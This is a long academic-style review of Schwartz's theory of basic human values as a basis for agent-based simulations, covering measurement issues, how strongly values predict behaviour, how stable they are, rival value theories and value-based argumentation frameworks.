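Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared samples from more than 60 countries and found broad agreement on the average ranking of the values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism are at the top. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism are in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power are at the bottom. Schwartz and Bardi attribute this agreement to what the values do for people and groups. For example, every society depends on its members to look after each other, while the open pursuit of power can set them against each other.

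The ten values fall in much the same order of average importance on the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The averages from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.95 among Israeli students, 0.99 among German students, and 0.83 between two separate Italian samples.

A single value's rank can still change a lot when the wording changes. Achievement came ninth out of ten in both countries of the ESS pilot, although it had ranked between third and seventh in all earlier European samples. Schwartz suspected that the cause was a portrait of someone who "likes to impress other people", which few respondents would want to say of themselves. The final version describes someone who hopes that people will recognise his achievements. A modeller's estimate of how much Europeans care about success therefore depends partly on how one sentence is worded.

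The 2012 samples give a similar ranking for the narrower values, with some surprises. On the six-point scale, caring for people close to oneself had the highest centred average (5.41) and the two forms of power the lowest (3.05 and 3.12). Hedonism came third, perhaps because most respondents were students. Protecting nature came 15th of 19, well below the other two parts of universalism. People also disagreed much more about wealth and other resources than about caring, since the standard deviation was 1.22 for the former and half that for caring.

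If a modeller gives each agent randomly chosen priorities, about as many agents will rank power first as will rank benevolence first. No society in these averages has that pattern, so the simulation may show more conflict than a real population would.

### Separating neighbouring values

The most persistent criticism of the measurements concerns the ESS form. Davidov and his colleagues, including Schwartz, used factor analysis and found that only the values of hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security were distinct. The other six merged into three pairs of neighbours: power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence.

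In *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) tested the 40-item PVQ on 395 German students and rejected the model with ten values, since their program flagged 78 places where it might be wrong. They blame the choice of items, not the values themselves. For example, one PVQ item for power describes a person who wants to be rich, while the other two describe people who want to be in charge. They argue that being rich may be a source of power but is not power itself, and could equally be seen as an ambitious person's goal. They propose 15 narrower values with more uniform items.

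Schwartz chose varied items on purpose, because two nearly identical portraits would correlate more strongly but cover only part of a broad value. He also argues that an item's place on the circle depends on its correlations, both positive and negative, with all the other items, so a test of agreement within one value ignores most of this information. If values form a continuum, items near a boundary will also overlap with the neighboring value.

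All three pairs of values that merged in the ESS data are neighbours on the circle, so the critics' finding does little to undermine the circle itself. It is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the ten ESS scores as separate measurements. The 2012 revision partly addressed the criticism by using narrower values and more uniform items, and no two of its 19 values correlated above 0.80 in the factor analysis.

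Low reliability adds to the problem. Across the six countries that tested the final ESS form, reliability was 0.39 for tradition and 0.45 for self-direction, compared with 0.75 for hedonism. Tradition is measured with two items, and a reliability of 0.39 means that they correlate at only about 0.24. One is about being humble and modest and the other about following customs, and plenty of people care about only one of them. The four higher-order values were more reliable, at 0.68 to 0.76. A simulation that copies a single respondent's tradition score into an agent also copies a good deal of noise, so the four broader scores are safer inputs unless the finer distinctions matter.

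### Comparing countries

Suppose the average score for benevolence is higher in one country than in another. People there may care more about benevolence, or they may react differently to the questions. Researchers call a questionnaire *measurement invariant* if it works in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer shows what this requires:

answer = *a* + *b* × (importance of the value) + error.

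In the weakest form of invariance, the same items reflect the same values everywhere. In the next form, *b* is also equal across countries, so a given difference in importance changes the answer by the same amount. Researchers can then compare correlations across countries, such as the link between benevolence and volunteering. To compare averages, they also need *a* to be equal. If politeness leads everyone in one country to slightly overstate how much they value being helpful, *a* is higher there, and the country will look more benevolent than it is. Centring does not solve this, because it removes a person's general habit of answering high or low, but not a national habit that affects one item.

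Several studies found that the PVQ failed the strictest of these tests. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* gives a more favourable result for the 19-value questionnaire. In data from eight countries, an exact test had supported comparisons of averages for 10 of the 19 values, while an approximate test, which tolerates small differences between countries, supported them for all 19. How small those differences must be is a matter of judgement. Rankings of countries by a single value deserve caution, particularly when their scores are close. This problem doesn't affect the shape of the circle within each country, which doesn't depend on *a*.

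### Who answers, and how truthfully

The circle is less clear in some samples. The SVS worked poorly among Black South Africans and among 12-year-old girls in Uganda. The PVQ produced a much better structure in both groups, though a few values were still not clearly separated. This improvement suggests that the SVS's abstract wording was part of the problem, but some of the ten values may also be less distinct where fewer people have had Western-style schooling.

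The older evidence also relies heavily on people who are easy to reach. Among the samples from 67 countries, Schwartz counts 111 of undergraduates and 74 of schoolteachers, but only 16 that represent a whole country or region. In the 2012 study, 3,909 of the 6,059 respondents were students, some of whom took part for course credit or the chance of a prize. The researchers considered this sufficient because they wanted to test the structure rather than compare countries. The ESS samples are less open to this objection because they represent national populations, and they show the circle clearly, but they come from a fairly prosperous part of the world.

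All of these scores are self-reports, and people may endorse values they do not hold. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people's tendency to present themselves in a good light is unrelated to their tendency to rate values as important. This counts against the simplest form of the concern, but the evidence comes from only two countries. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, though it is less clear what a model's self-reports describe.

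The maps are meant to support the claim in Schwartz (2022) that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. But the maps come from differences between people. Those who rate tradition relatively high tend to rate stimulation relatively low. This pattern would appear if each person felt a conflict between the two, but also if people grew up with one or the other and never felt any conflict. The design of an agent that weighs tradition against stimulation before each decision therefore relies on Schwartz's account of why the circle exists, for which the survey data are only indirect evidence.

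## How strongly do values guide behaviour, and how stable are they?

A modeller who gives an agent fixed values and bases its actions on them assumes that people's values strongly affect what they do and do not change. Research on people supports only a weak version of the first assumption. The second is reasonable over short periods of ordinary life, but less so when someone moves abroad or lives through a crisis.

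### How strong is the link?

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) asked whether people act in ways that express the values they consider important. In three studies, they related the ten values to common, recurrent behaviours, using self-reports and ratings by others. Stimulation and tradition had strong links to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction had moderate links, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence had only marginal ones.

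Values mostly correlate with behaviour as the theory predicts. *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia* tested the 19 narrower values. Eighteen correlated more positively with the behaviour chosen in advance to express them than with any other behaviour, and all 19 correlated negatively with behaviours that express opposing values.

According to Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.1 weak and one of 0.3 moderate. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in behaviour that a value explains, so 0.1 means 1% and 0.3 means 9%. The rest comes from other values, circumstances and measurement error.

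Suppose a value and a behaviour both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. About 60% of people who care more than average about the value will show more of the behaviour than average, compared with about 40% of those who care less. If a modeller makes every agent with a high benevolence score help and every agent with a low score refuse, the simulation will link value and behaviour far more strongly than a correlation of 0.3 does.

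Some of the unexplained variance comes from poor measurement of values. The ESS value scores, for example, have an average reliability of only about 0.57. If the errors are random and researchers measure the behaviour perfectly, an observed correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.3/√0.57, or about 0.40, which explains 16% of the variance. An agent's exact value weights should therefore predict its acts somewhat better than survey scores predict a person's, but other causes should still matter more.

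Lee and colleagues also propose that a value relates more strongly to behaviour when it is more important to the person. They tested this in a large, varied sample with quantile correlations, which estimate a relation at different points of a distribution rather than averaging across it. They summarise their answer in the subtitle, "It depends on value importance". A modeller who follows them would make each extra point of importance add more to an agent's motivation when the value is already important. Raising a value from very low to fairly low should barely change what the agent does.

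Researchers can also predict behaviour better by considering several values together. Schwartz explains in *Value Priorities and Behavior* that researchers had usually selected a few target values or searched a whole list for significant associations. He proposes relating behaviour to the value system as a whole instead. In an invented example, cooperation correlates at 0.3 with benevolence and at −0.3 with power, and the two values correlate at −0.3 with each other. Benevolence alone explains 9% of the variance in cooperation, while benevolence minus power explains about 14%.

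### Fifteen behaviours in 25 countries

In *The (re)genesis of values*, Miles (2015) examined a much wider range of behaviours, using ESS data on 47,537 people in 25 countries. The 15 self-reported behaviours, which included prayer, housework, voting and watching television, covered six domains: religion, social life, family, helping or cheating others, politics, and use of time. Miles combined the values into two scores, one for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement and one for conservation versus openness to change.

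People with different values also differ in age, income and religion, which could explain differences in their behaviour. Miles therefore sorted the respondents in each country into groups of about 25 whose backgrounds predicted similar values. He then tested whether differences in values within these groups were associated with differences in behaviour. In the average country, at least one of the two scores had a statistically significant association with 59% of the behaviours, and this share ranged from 27% in Hungary to 87% in Germany. Two independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce a false positive for only about 10% of behaviours, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

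These percentages show how widely values matter, but not how much. With about 1,900 respondents per country, a correlation of around 0.05 is statistically significant even though it explains only 0.25% of the variance. One of the larger estimates was for the link between self-transcendence and caring for people outside one's household. The standardised coefficient reached 0.18 in one country, or roughly 3% of the variance.

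The same value score could also have a positive link to a behaviour in some countries and a negative one in others. This was true of six behaviours, including voting, divorce and dishonest acts such as avoiding taxes. A modeller therefore can't safely estimate a value's effect in one country and use that estimate for agents in another.

The ESS asks about values and past behaviour in the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. In a second study, Miles measured values first and then gave 907 online participants ten tickets each for a real raffle. They could transfer as many as they liked to the next person taking the survey. Some had to remember the number 24601358 while deciding, and the others the much easier 20002000. Miles intended the harder number to leave participants little capacity for deliberate thought, so that they would have to act on impulse.

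For participants with the harder number, an increase of one standard deviation in self-transcendence multiplied the odds of giving five tickets rather than fewer by about 1.7. Self-transcendence had no clear effect for those with the easier number. This fits Schwartz's view that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions. But the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant once Miles weighted the sample to resemble the population. He also measured people's values rather than changing them, so something else could have caused both the values and the generosity.

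Some sociologists doubt that values explain behaviour at all. Miles discusses an old objection that such explanations are circular, because researchers see people pursuing money, infer that they value it, and then explain the pursuit by the value. He replies that Schwartz's questionnaires measure values separately from behaviour. This is mostly right, but some statements in the Portrait Values Questionnaire come close to describing behaviour, such as that someone likes to do things in an original way. This could make the correlations between values and behaviour look stronger than they are.

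*On the Other Side of Values*, published in 2020 partly in response to Miles, argues that values are an unstable basis for explanation and recommends recasting discussions of values in terms of interests. A modeller can include both. An agent's debts or job can give it reasons to act that have little to do with its value priorities, and a model that omits such reasons may overstate how much values influence behaviour.

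### From a value to an act

Several things must happen before a value affects what someone does. The situation must first *activate* it, so Anna's concern for honesty will not make her report an error in a figure if she has not noticed it. Miles argues that values central to a person's sense of self are activated more easily. He cites experiments by Verplanken and Holland, in which environmental values influenced people's consumer choices if those values were part of how they defined themselves.

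The person must also see the act as serving the value, and this depends on culture. Tradition and conformity may motivate marriage where people regard it as a social duty, while hedonism and stimulation may motivate it where they regard it as a route to personal fulfilment. Similarly, a wish to conform leads to different behaviour in a church group and in a gang. The theory doesn't specify which acts serve which values in a given society, so a modeller has to find this out or make an assumption.

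People may also need to feel personally responsible before they act on their values. In ESS data from 23 countries, people who worried more about climate change were more likely to support climate policies and to take personal steps against it. Feelings of personal responsibility explained most of the link between worry and personal steps, but only part of the link between worry and policy support. Two agents that care equally about nature could therefore both support a fuel tax, while only the one that feels responsible stops driving.

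Even someone who feels responsible needs the means to act. In her study of American families, Annette Lareau (2003) argued that middle-class and working-class parents both wanted to be good parents but differed in how well they could get schools to respond. Middle-class parents knew how to work with teachers to get better results for their children. A modeller who inferred the parents' values from those results would underestimate how much the working-class parents cared about their children.

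*Habit* can also keep values from guiding behaviour. Someone who has driven to work for ten years may never ask whether the drive fits her concern for nature. Her values might start to influence how she travels only when something interrupts the routine, such as roadworks or a new bus line.

### Why norms weaken the link

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain why some values have much weaker links to behaviour than others. If a group expects everyone to do something, even people who care little about the corresponding value will usually do it.

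Suppose half the staff of a firm give high priority to benevolence and half give it low priority. The firm expects everyone to cover for sick colleagues, and 95% of the first group and 90% of the second do so. The correlation between benevolence and covering for colleagues is then only about 0.1. Without this norm, the figures might be 70% and 40%, and the correlation would be 0.3. The norm weakens the correlation by making people behave more alike, even though their values still differ as much.

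This would explain the odd result that valuing conformity is only weakly related to conforming behaviour. Rules and social pressure get most people to conform, however much they value conformity. Few norms govern whether people seek adventure, so how much they value stimulation can affect their behaviour more.

The norm explanation also fits Miles's finding that values predicted more behaviours in countries with more personal freedom. His model implies that if Turkey became as free as Denmark, the share of behaviours that values predict there would rise from 46% to 64%. But he compared only 24 countries, and the result barely reached statistical significance. Value questionnaires tend to separate the values more clearly in economically developed countries, so better measurement may explain part of the pattern.

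### How stable are values?

Values can be stable in one sense and change in another. Suppose researchers measure how much four people value security before and after a crisis. The table gives invented centred scores for two possible outcomes.

| Person | Before | After, if everyone's concern rises | After, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Omar | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
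| Lina | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Paul | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

A retest correlation relates people's scores at one time to their scores at a later time. Suppose four people rate the importance of security twice. If every rating rises by one point, the correlation is 1, even though all four now care more about security. If their ratings go from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is −1, although the average has not changed. Individuals' values can therefore change even when the retest correlation is high or the national average is stable.

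Measurement error lowers retest correlations too. Even if nobody's values changed, random error would keep the correlation near the score's reliability, which is 0.57 for a typical ESS value score and 0.39 for tradition. A retest correlation of 0.6 on this questionnaire could therefore come from people whose values had hardly changed.

When researchers asked people who knew the respondents to rate the respondents' values on more than one occasion, these ratings were at least as stable as the respondents' own, both in each person's position relative to others and in the order of values within each person. This suggests that the stability of self-ratings does not come only from people holding on to a fixed picture of themselves.

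Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, summarise psychological studies as suggesting that people typically form their values before adulthood. After that, values may change only in serious crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, or through life-changing events, such as moving abroad. A pandemic affects nearly everyone at once, so it could shift the average importance of a value while changing little about how people rank relative to each other on it. Moving abroad affects only some people, so it is more likely to change that ranking.

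People whose values differ from others' after a life transition may have held those values beforehand. Bardi and colleagues (2014) followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation early on, which suggests that they chose it partly because of their values. The migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, showed more evidence of values adapting afterwards. A modeller who has police agents acquire police values through their work may therefore attribute to training values that recruits already had.

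Behaviour can also change while the order of values stays the same. Melnyk and colleagues cite the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's classification, which separates changes in priorities from changes in how people understand a value or put it into concrete terms. Someone may care about nature as much as ever but stop flying after learning how much carbon dioxide a flight produces. An agent whose values have fixed importance can reproduce this change if it can revise its beliefs about which acts serve those values.

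### What an agent needs besides values

Fixed priorities are a sensible default for a simulation that covers a few months of ordinary life. A model of migration or of a long crisis should at least test what happens when priorities change.

As well as values, the agent's behaviour should depend on norms, habits and limited means, with some randomness to represent causes the model leaves out. A modeller can check how strongly values guide the agents by correlating their priorities with their behaviour. If the correlation is 0.9, values guide these agents far more tightly than they appear to guide people. The correlation should also fall when the modeller adds a strong norm that everyone help, because agents who care little about benevolence will then help too.

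## Why is it treated as the leading theory of values?

Values explain only a modest share of what people do, so a modeller has reason to ask whether another theory of values would do better than Schwartz's. People who call his theory the leading one may mean that researchers use it most, that it has the best evidence, or that it is the easiest to build into a formal model. It is clearly the most used. Strong evidence also supports its account of how values relate to each other, but it is less certain that it predicts behaviour better than other theories do. Whether it suits a formal model best depends on what the model is for.

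### Who uses it

Schwartz's 1992 article setting out the ten values had about 14,800 citations on Google Scholar by April 2019. A search that month for the names of his two questionnaires found about 4,790 texts from the previous ten years, compared with 2,780 for Rokeach's survey. The psychology article *Social values as arguments* describes Schwartz's model as the "most influential and empirically supported" account of how people organise their values.

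The theory is popular partly because it is already widely used. The European Social Survey (ESS) includes Schwartz's short questionnaire, so anyone who uses the survey to study voting or health gets value scores without collecting them. That would make the theory popular even if a rival were slightly better.

The best overview of how modellers use theories of values is the 2024 editorial by Melnyk and colleagues, which introduces eight papers on modelling values in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. They write that psychological theories of values are the most popular among agent-based modellers because they have extensive empirical grounding. Four of the eight teams used Schwartz's theory, and all four cited the 2012 version with 19 values. Of the other four, one used the political scientist John Zaller's work on public opinion, one the philosophy of John Dewey,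 and two named no theory of values.

Eight papers are a small sample, and the editors co-wrote two of them, including one of the four that use Schwartz. Melnyk and colleagues also say that explicitly building values into agent-based models is not yet common practice, so Schwartz's theory leads in a small field.

Of the four teams that used Schwartz's theory, only two calibrated their models with the ESS, meaning they adjusted the models' numbers to match the survey data. One of the others drew on interviews, and the other used no empirical data on values. Another team calibrated with the ESS but named no value theory. So when modellers choose Schwartz's theory for its empirical grounding, they may be relying on tests that psychologists have already done rather than on data about the people they are simulating.

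### Five rivals

Rokeach's list of 36 values, Inglehart's contrast between materialists and post-materialists, and Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures are all older than Schwartz's theory. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, started with surveys of IBM employees. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to explain why people differ in what they consider right and wrong. The fifth rival is the functional theory of Valdiney Gouveia, a Brazilian psychologist, which sorts values by the goals they guide people towards and the needs they express.

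| Theory | What it describes | Number of values | Structure among them | Instrument | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Individuals | 10, or 19 in the refined version | Circle of compatible and conflicting values | SVS and PVQ | Samples from more than 80 countries, including the ESS |
| Rokeach | Individuals | 36 | Two lists, with no predicted conflicts | Rokeach Value Survey | Mostly Rokeach's own American surveys |
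| Hofstede | Countries | 6 dimensions | Separate dimensions | Values Survey Module | IBM employees, later other groups |
| Inglehart | Societies and individuals | 2 | Opposite ends of one scale | Choices among goals for the country | World Values Survey |
| Moral foundations | Individuals' moral judgements | 5 in the original questionnaire | Care and fairness in one group; loyalty, authority and sanctity in another | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Large samples of online volunteers |
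| Gouveia | Individuals | 6 | Grid of three kinds of goal and two kinds of need | Basic Values Survey | Mostly Brazilian samples, with some from other countries |

Rokeach's list is more specific. It treats honesty and helpfulness as separate values, so an agent with his values, unlike one with Schwartz's ten, could care more about being honest than about being helpful. But his 36 values make 630 pairs, and Rokeach does not explain which of them conflict. A modeller would have to decide this for each pair or treat all the values as unrelated.

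Hofstede's dimensions suit a model in which everyone in a country shares a culture. One of them, power distance, is how far people accept an unequal distribution of power, which is useful for simulating how employees in different countries respond to a boss. Hofstede argued that his dimensions exist only at the level of countries, so a modeller can't use them to represent how two colleagues in the same office differ. Schwartz has a separate theory of culture, with seven orientations such as hierarchy and egalitarianism. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) describes one study which found that these orientations were related to international trade while Hofstede's dimensions were not. Another study found that both were related to measures of peacefulness about equally strongly.

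*Inglehart* says more about change over time. He found that as countries grow richer, their people tend to shift from materialist to post-materialist values. Hanel and his co-authors cite a 2013 study in which Inglehart's measure was less reliable than Schwartz's but more consistent in predicting outcomes such as church attendance, life satisfaction and openness to immigration. However, Inglehart's measure is a single scale that leaves out benevolence and power, so it would be of little use in a simulation of who helps whom.

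*Moral foundations theory* describes moral disagreement in more detail. It scores loyalty separately from care, whereas Schwartz's ten values put both under benevolence. This would help a modeller simulate Anna's reluctance to report her colleague. However, the theory does not include ambition, pleasure or novelty, so it could not explain why she might leave accounting for a riskier job.

Gouveia's theory has only six values and gives a reason for each. Gouveia and Schwartz publicly disputed whether this makes it better than Schwartz's theory, as described below.

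### Does Schwartz's theory predict behaviour better?

Few studies have compared value theories directly. In one that did, Hanel and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. The students also reported how often they helped others and acted in environmentally friendly ways, and how good their mental health was.

The main comparison left out four questionnaires. Hofstede's, Inglehart's and one based on an older theory by Eduard Spranger were too unreliable, and Rokeach's raised statistical problems because its scores were too closely related to each other. This is hardly fair to Hofstede, whose questionnaire is meant for comparing countries.

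Schwartz's 19 values explained 14% of the variance in helping, 16% in mental health and 23% in environmental behaviour, after a correction for the number of values. Gouveia's six values explained 6%, 3% and 8%, and the figure for mental health was not statistically significant. Adding Gouveia's values to Schwartz's did not significantly improve any of the three predictions. However, in a follow-up analysis that kept only the values correlated with each outcome, one of Gouveia's values added to the prediction of helping.

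Part of Schwartz's lead may come from the wording of the questionnaire items, a possibility Hanel and colleagues raise. The value most strongly correlated with environmental behaviour was protection of nature, at 0.48, and one item for it reads "It is important to her to care for nature". Someone who agrees with that will probably also say that she turns off unused lights. Schwartz's questionnaire also has 57 items to Gouveia's 18, which gives it more chances to touch on the behaviour being studied.

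However, Hanel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lima, who found that Gouveia's values correlated slightly more strongly with people's intentions and reported behaviour than Schwartz's did. The Cardiff sample was also narrow, since 212 of the 236 students in the main analysis were women and their average age was 20. The Cardiff study is therefore good evidence that the longer questionnaire predicted more in this group, but weak evidence that Schwartz's theory is better in general.

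The claim that the theory is the best supported rests more on the circle, which has appeared, with some variation, in samples from many countries. But psychologists disagree about whether the circle covers every value. Schwartz starts from a theory, while researchers who take the lexical approach start from a language's words for values and study how people's ratings of them group together. *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues, 2017) responds to Schwartz's criticisms and discusses how well each approach covers the field. Starting from words can reveal values that a theorist has overlooked, but many words in a dictionary refer to things that are not values in Schwartz's sense.

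Schwartz's theory may miss a distinction that Spranger's makes. Spranger described an aesthetic type of person and a theoretical type, who strives for knowledge and truth, but Hanel and colleagues note that Schwartz does not explicitly separate artistic from intellectual interests. Two agents could therefore have identical scores on all ten values even if one is devoted to music and the other to physics.

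### The dispute with Gouveia

Gouveia accepts much of Schwartz's account of the content of values but wants a better explanation of where their structure comes from. *Guiding Actions and Expressing Needs* (Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues, 2015) begins with two functions of values. Values guide actions towards personal goals, social goals or "central" goals, which are compatible with both. They also express needs, either for survival or for thriving, which includes learning, variety and affection.

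Combining three kinds of goal with two kinds of need gives six values. *Promotion* (power, prestige and success) and *excitement* (emotion, pleasure and sexuality) serve personal goals. *Normative* values (obedience, religiosity and tradition) and *interactive* values (affection, belonging and support) serve social goals. *Existence* (health, stability and survival) and *suprapersonal* values (beauty, knowledge and maturity) serve central goals. In each pair, the first value expresses survival needs and the second thriving needs.

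Schwartz places security and universalism between personal and social interests because each includes some specific values that serve the individual and others that serve the group. Security, for instance, includes both health and social order. One objection from Gouveia and colleagues is that this mix does not explain why such values lie in between. In their own theory, health and knowledge lie there because people need them whichever goals they pursue.

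Gouveia also objects to the changing number of Schwartz's values, which went from seven in 1987 to ten in 1992 and 19 in 2012. He argues that the structure is partly arbitrary if researchers can redraw the boundaries after seeing the data. He thinks the number of values should follow from the theory, as his six follow from three goals and two needs.

Schwartz replied in *Functional theories of human values* (2014) that these criticisms were unwarranted. He argued that a simple theory of values should centre on a continuum of motives, that the two theories partly overlap, and that Gouveia could take elements from Schwartz's theory that his own lacks. On this view, choosing ten values or 19 does not change the theory, which predicts only that whatever values people recognise will form a circle based on their compatibilities and conflicts.

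Gouveia and his co-authors replied the same year with a test of their theory on data from 23 countries, collected with a different questionnaire. They argued that six values could account for those Schwartz had identified. Gouveia and colleagues later tested their theory on 5,176 Brazilian university students. As they had predicted, the central values lay between the personal and social ones on a map of the answers, and survival and thriving values fell into separate regions.

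The Cardiff data suggest that Schwartz and Gouveia describe much the same motives. Gouveia's normative values correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition, and promotion correlated at 0.59 with dominance over people. When Hanel and colleagues placed both sets of values on one map, Schwartz's structure mostly appeared, and Gouveia's values kept most of their predicted order. Some values did not fit, however. For example, Gouveia's existence values, such as health and stability, fell in the region for achievement, although they seem closer to security. The map fitted the correlations poorly, so the exact positions are weak evidence.

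Schwartz answers the complaint about the number of values well, since a continuum has no natural number of parts. But if that number is a matter of convenience, the theory's testable content lies in the order of the values around the circle, and Schwartz has revised parts of that order as new data came in. The broad oppositions between values have held up much better.

The criticism about mixed values is also weaker than it was. The 2012 version separates personal from societal security, and Schwartz now distinguishes values that protect people against anxiety from values of growth, much as Gouveia distinguishes survival from thriving. Both theories also distinguish values by whose interests they serve.

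Gouveia and Schwartz still differ about equality. Gouveia and colleagues say that someone who puts personal goals first may strongly endorse equality, because it is compatible with both personal and social goals. For Schwartz, equality belongs to universalism, which tends to conflict with power and achievement. A modeller who follows Gouveia would expect ambitious agents who also care a great deal about equality to be fairly common, while one who follows Schwartz would expect few. Gouveia's questionnaire does little to settle this, because equality is not among its 18 items.

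### How well it suits a formal model

Schwartz's theory gives a modeller a short list of values, an order of importance and a circle showing which values are likely to conflict, and the ESS adds scores for large, representative samples. None of the five rivals in the table offers all of this. Gouveia's theory comes closest in structure, and its six scores are easier to handle than Schwartz's ten, but there is far less public data for it.

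Even so, Schwartz's theory is not necessarily the best choice for every model. The Cardiff study also measured *social value orientation*, using a questionnaire that asks people to divide points between themselves and a stranger nine times. People who mostly choose the largest amount for themselves count as individualistic, those who choose the largest lead over the other person as competitive, and those who choose an equal split as prosocial. In a simulation where agents only share out resources, a modeller can use each type directly as a decision rule, whereas using benevolence requires first deciding how many points a benevolent agent would give away. However, social value orientation did not predict how often the Cardiff students helped others, so it may be less useful for modelling less artificial situations.

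The most direct test would be to run the same simulation with two theories of values and see which better reproduces real people's behaviour. Melnyk and colleagues recommend such comparisons for future research. Without them, the argument that Schwartz's theory produces better simulations rests mainly on how convenient it is to use.

### Individuals and institutions

Melnyk and colleagues point out that psychologists usually study individuals, or combine data from individuals, and so do not study what might happen in more social settings. Engineers and policymakers can also build values into technologies and institutions. For example, Anna's firm may have a rule that two people must check every report. The rule protects clients even if no current employee cares much about them, and nobody could learn about that protection from the employees' value scores.

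Schwartz's definition allows a group to have values, and his theory of culture describes whole societies. But researchers usually measure a society's values by averaging its members' answers. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object that averages hide how compatible people's values are within a culture. Boehnke knows the theory well, having earlier tested the circle with Schwartz.

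Witte and colleagues propose describing a culture by how many people hold each set of priorities, rather than by average scores. Suppose everyone in one country cares equally about tradition and stimulation, while in another, half the people put tradition first and stimulation last, and the other half do the reverse. The two countries have the same averages, but one would expect more conflict in the second. An agent-based model can easily represent the mix of priorities in each country, because it can give every agent the scores of a different respondent.

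The theory's focus on individuals is therefore less of a problem for agent-based modellers than for researchers who only compare countries. Modellers supply the interactions the theory leaves out, and can watch rules and institutions develop from them. The objection is stronger when they need to model the institution itself, as with the firm's two-person check.

### Concerns the ten values do not name

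Philosophers and designers of technology often discuss values such as privacy, justice and sustainability. Privacy is not one of Schwartz's ten basic values or the 19 narrower ones. People may want it so they can live as they choose (self-direction), be safe from fraud (security) or avoid embarrassment (face). A high score for security does not by itself determine whether an agent would accept street cameras. The agent might accept them because they deter crime, or reject them because somebody could misuse the recordings.

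Other concerns fit the theory better. Sustainability is close to protection of nature, one of the 19 values, and justice falls under universalism. Schwartz could also reply that basic values are supposed to be broad, and that privacy is a more specific concern through which people pursue several of them. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the modeller to work out how privacy connects to those values.

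Some modellers avoid the problem by choosing concrete values for their topic. Two of the teams in the 2024 collection did so without naming a theory. The agents in a model of diets weigh price, taste, ethics and health, and those in a model of fisheries have financial, cultural, reputational and legal values. Such lists are easier to connect to decisions about food or fishing, but they must be rewritten for another topic and come with no predictions about which values conflict.

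### Where values come from

Schwartz explains why people everywhere have values such as security and benevolence, but says much less about how interactions between people produce new values. A model with Schwartz's ten values can represent most of the kinds of value change in Ibo van de Poel's classification by adjusting the agents' beliefs or the weights they give to each value. But the classification also includes the emergence of a new value, which a model with a fixed list of values can't represent.

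Some modellers therefore start from a *pragmatist* account, which builds on Dewey's philosophy. Pragmatists hold that people form and revise their values when they meet problems that their existing values do not help them solve. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, turned one such account into an agent-based model. In their simulated society, technologies cause moral problems, and people's values may change in response. The society's values also partly shape its technologies, so each can keep changing the other.

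De Wildt and van de Poel used a model to test whether this account could reproduce four phenomena: societies always have values, which remain fairly stable; some societies are more open to change than others; some go through moral revolutions, in which their values change fundamentally; and some become locked in to their existing values. The model reproduced all four. This shows that the account is coherent enough to generate these patterns, but not that real values change in this way, because the model used no empirical data on values and another account might produce the same patterns. De Wildt and van de Poel call the results promising and recommend more research comparing the account with others.

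Schwartz might say that an apparently new value such as sustainability is only a new expression of universalism. If so, a modeller can represent its rise by changing the agents' beliefs, which is simpler than letting them invent values and probably sufficient for a simulation of a few years. The pragmatist approach is more useful in a simulation of several generations, because the modeller may not know in advance what people will come to care about. The two can also be combined. One team in the 2024 collection used both Schwartz's theory and van de Poel's classification to study how values and institutions changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

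## How does an artificial agent choose an action by its values?

Schwartz's theory does not include a decision rule, so a programmer must decide how an agent combines conflicting values and whether a value matters less once the agent has served it. Much of the early work on this problem came from researchers who study legal and moral argument, and builders of social simulations then adapted it.

### From arguments to agents

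Value-based argumentation deals with disputes in which both sides may have their facts right but rank values differently. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) attaches one value to each argument and distinguishes attacking an argument from defeating it. An attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, unless another argument defeats the attacker.

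In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The argument from necessity is that Hal was justified because he had to save his life. The property objection to this argument is that he infringed Carla's rights. The compensation argument against that objection, which also rests on property, is that her rights are intact if he pays her back. A life-based reply to the compensation argument is that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay.

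People who rank life above property accept the reply about poverty, so they do not insist on compensation. The property objection survives, but it is too weak to defeat the argument from necessity. People who rank property higher insist on compensation, which removes the objection to Hal taking the insulin. Both groups conclude that he may take it, but they disagree about whether he has to pay.

The method needs only a ranking of the values, so a small benefit to a higher value outweighs any benefit to a lower one. To test whether everyone should accept an argument, a program may in the worst case have to check every possible ranking. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, though Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

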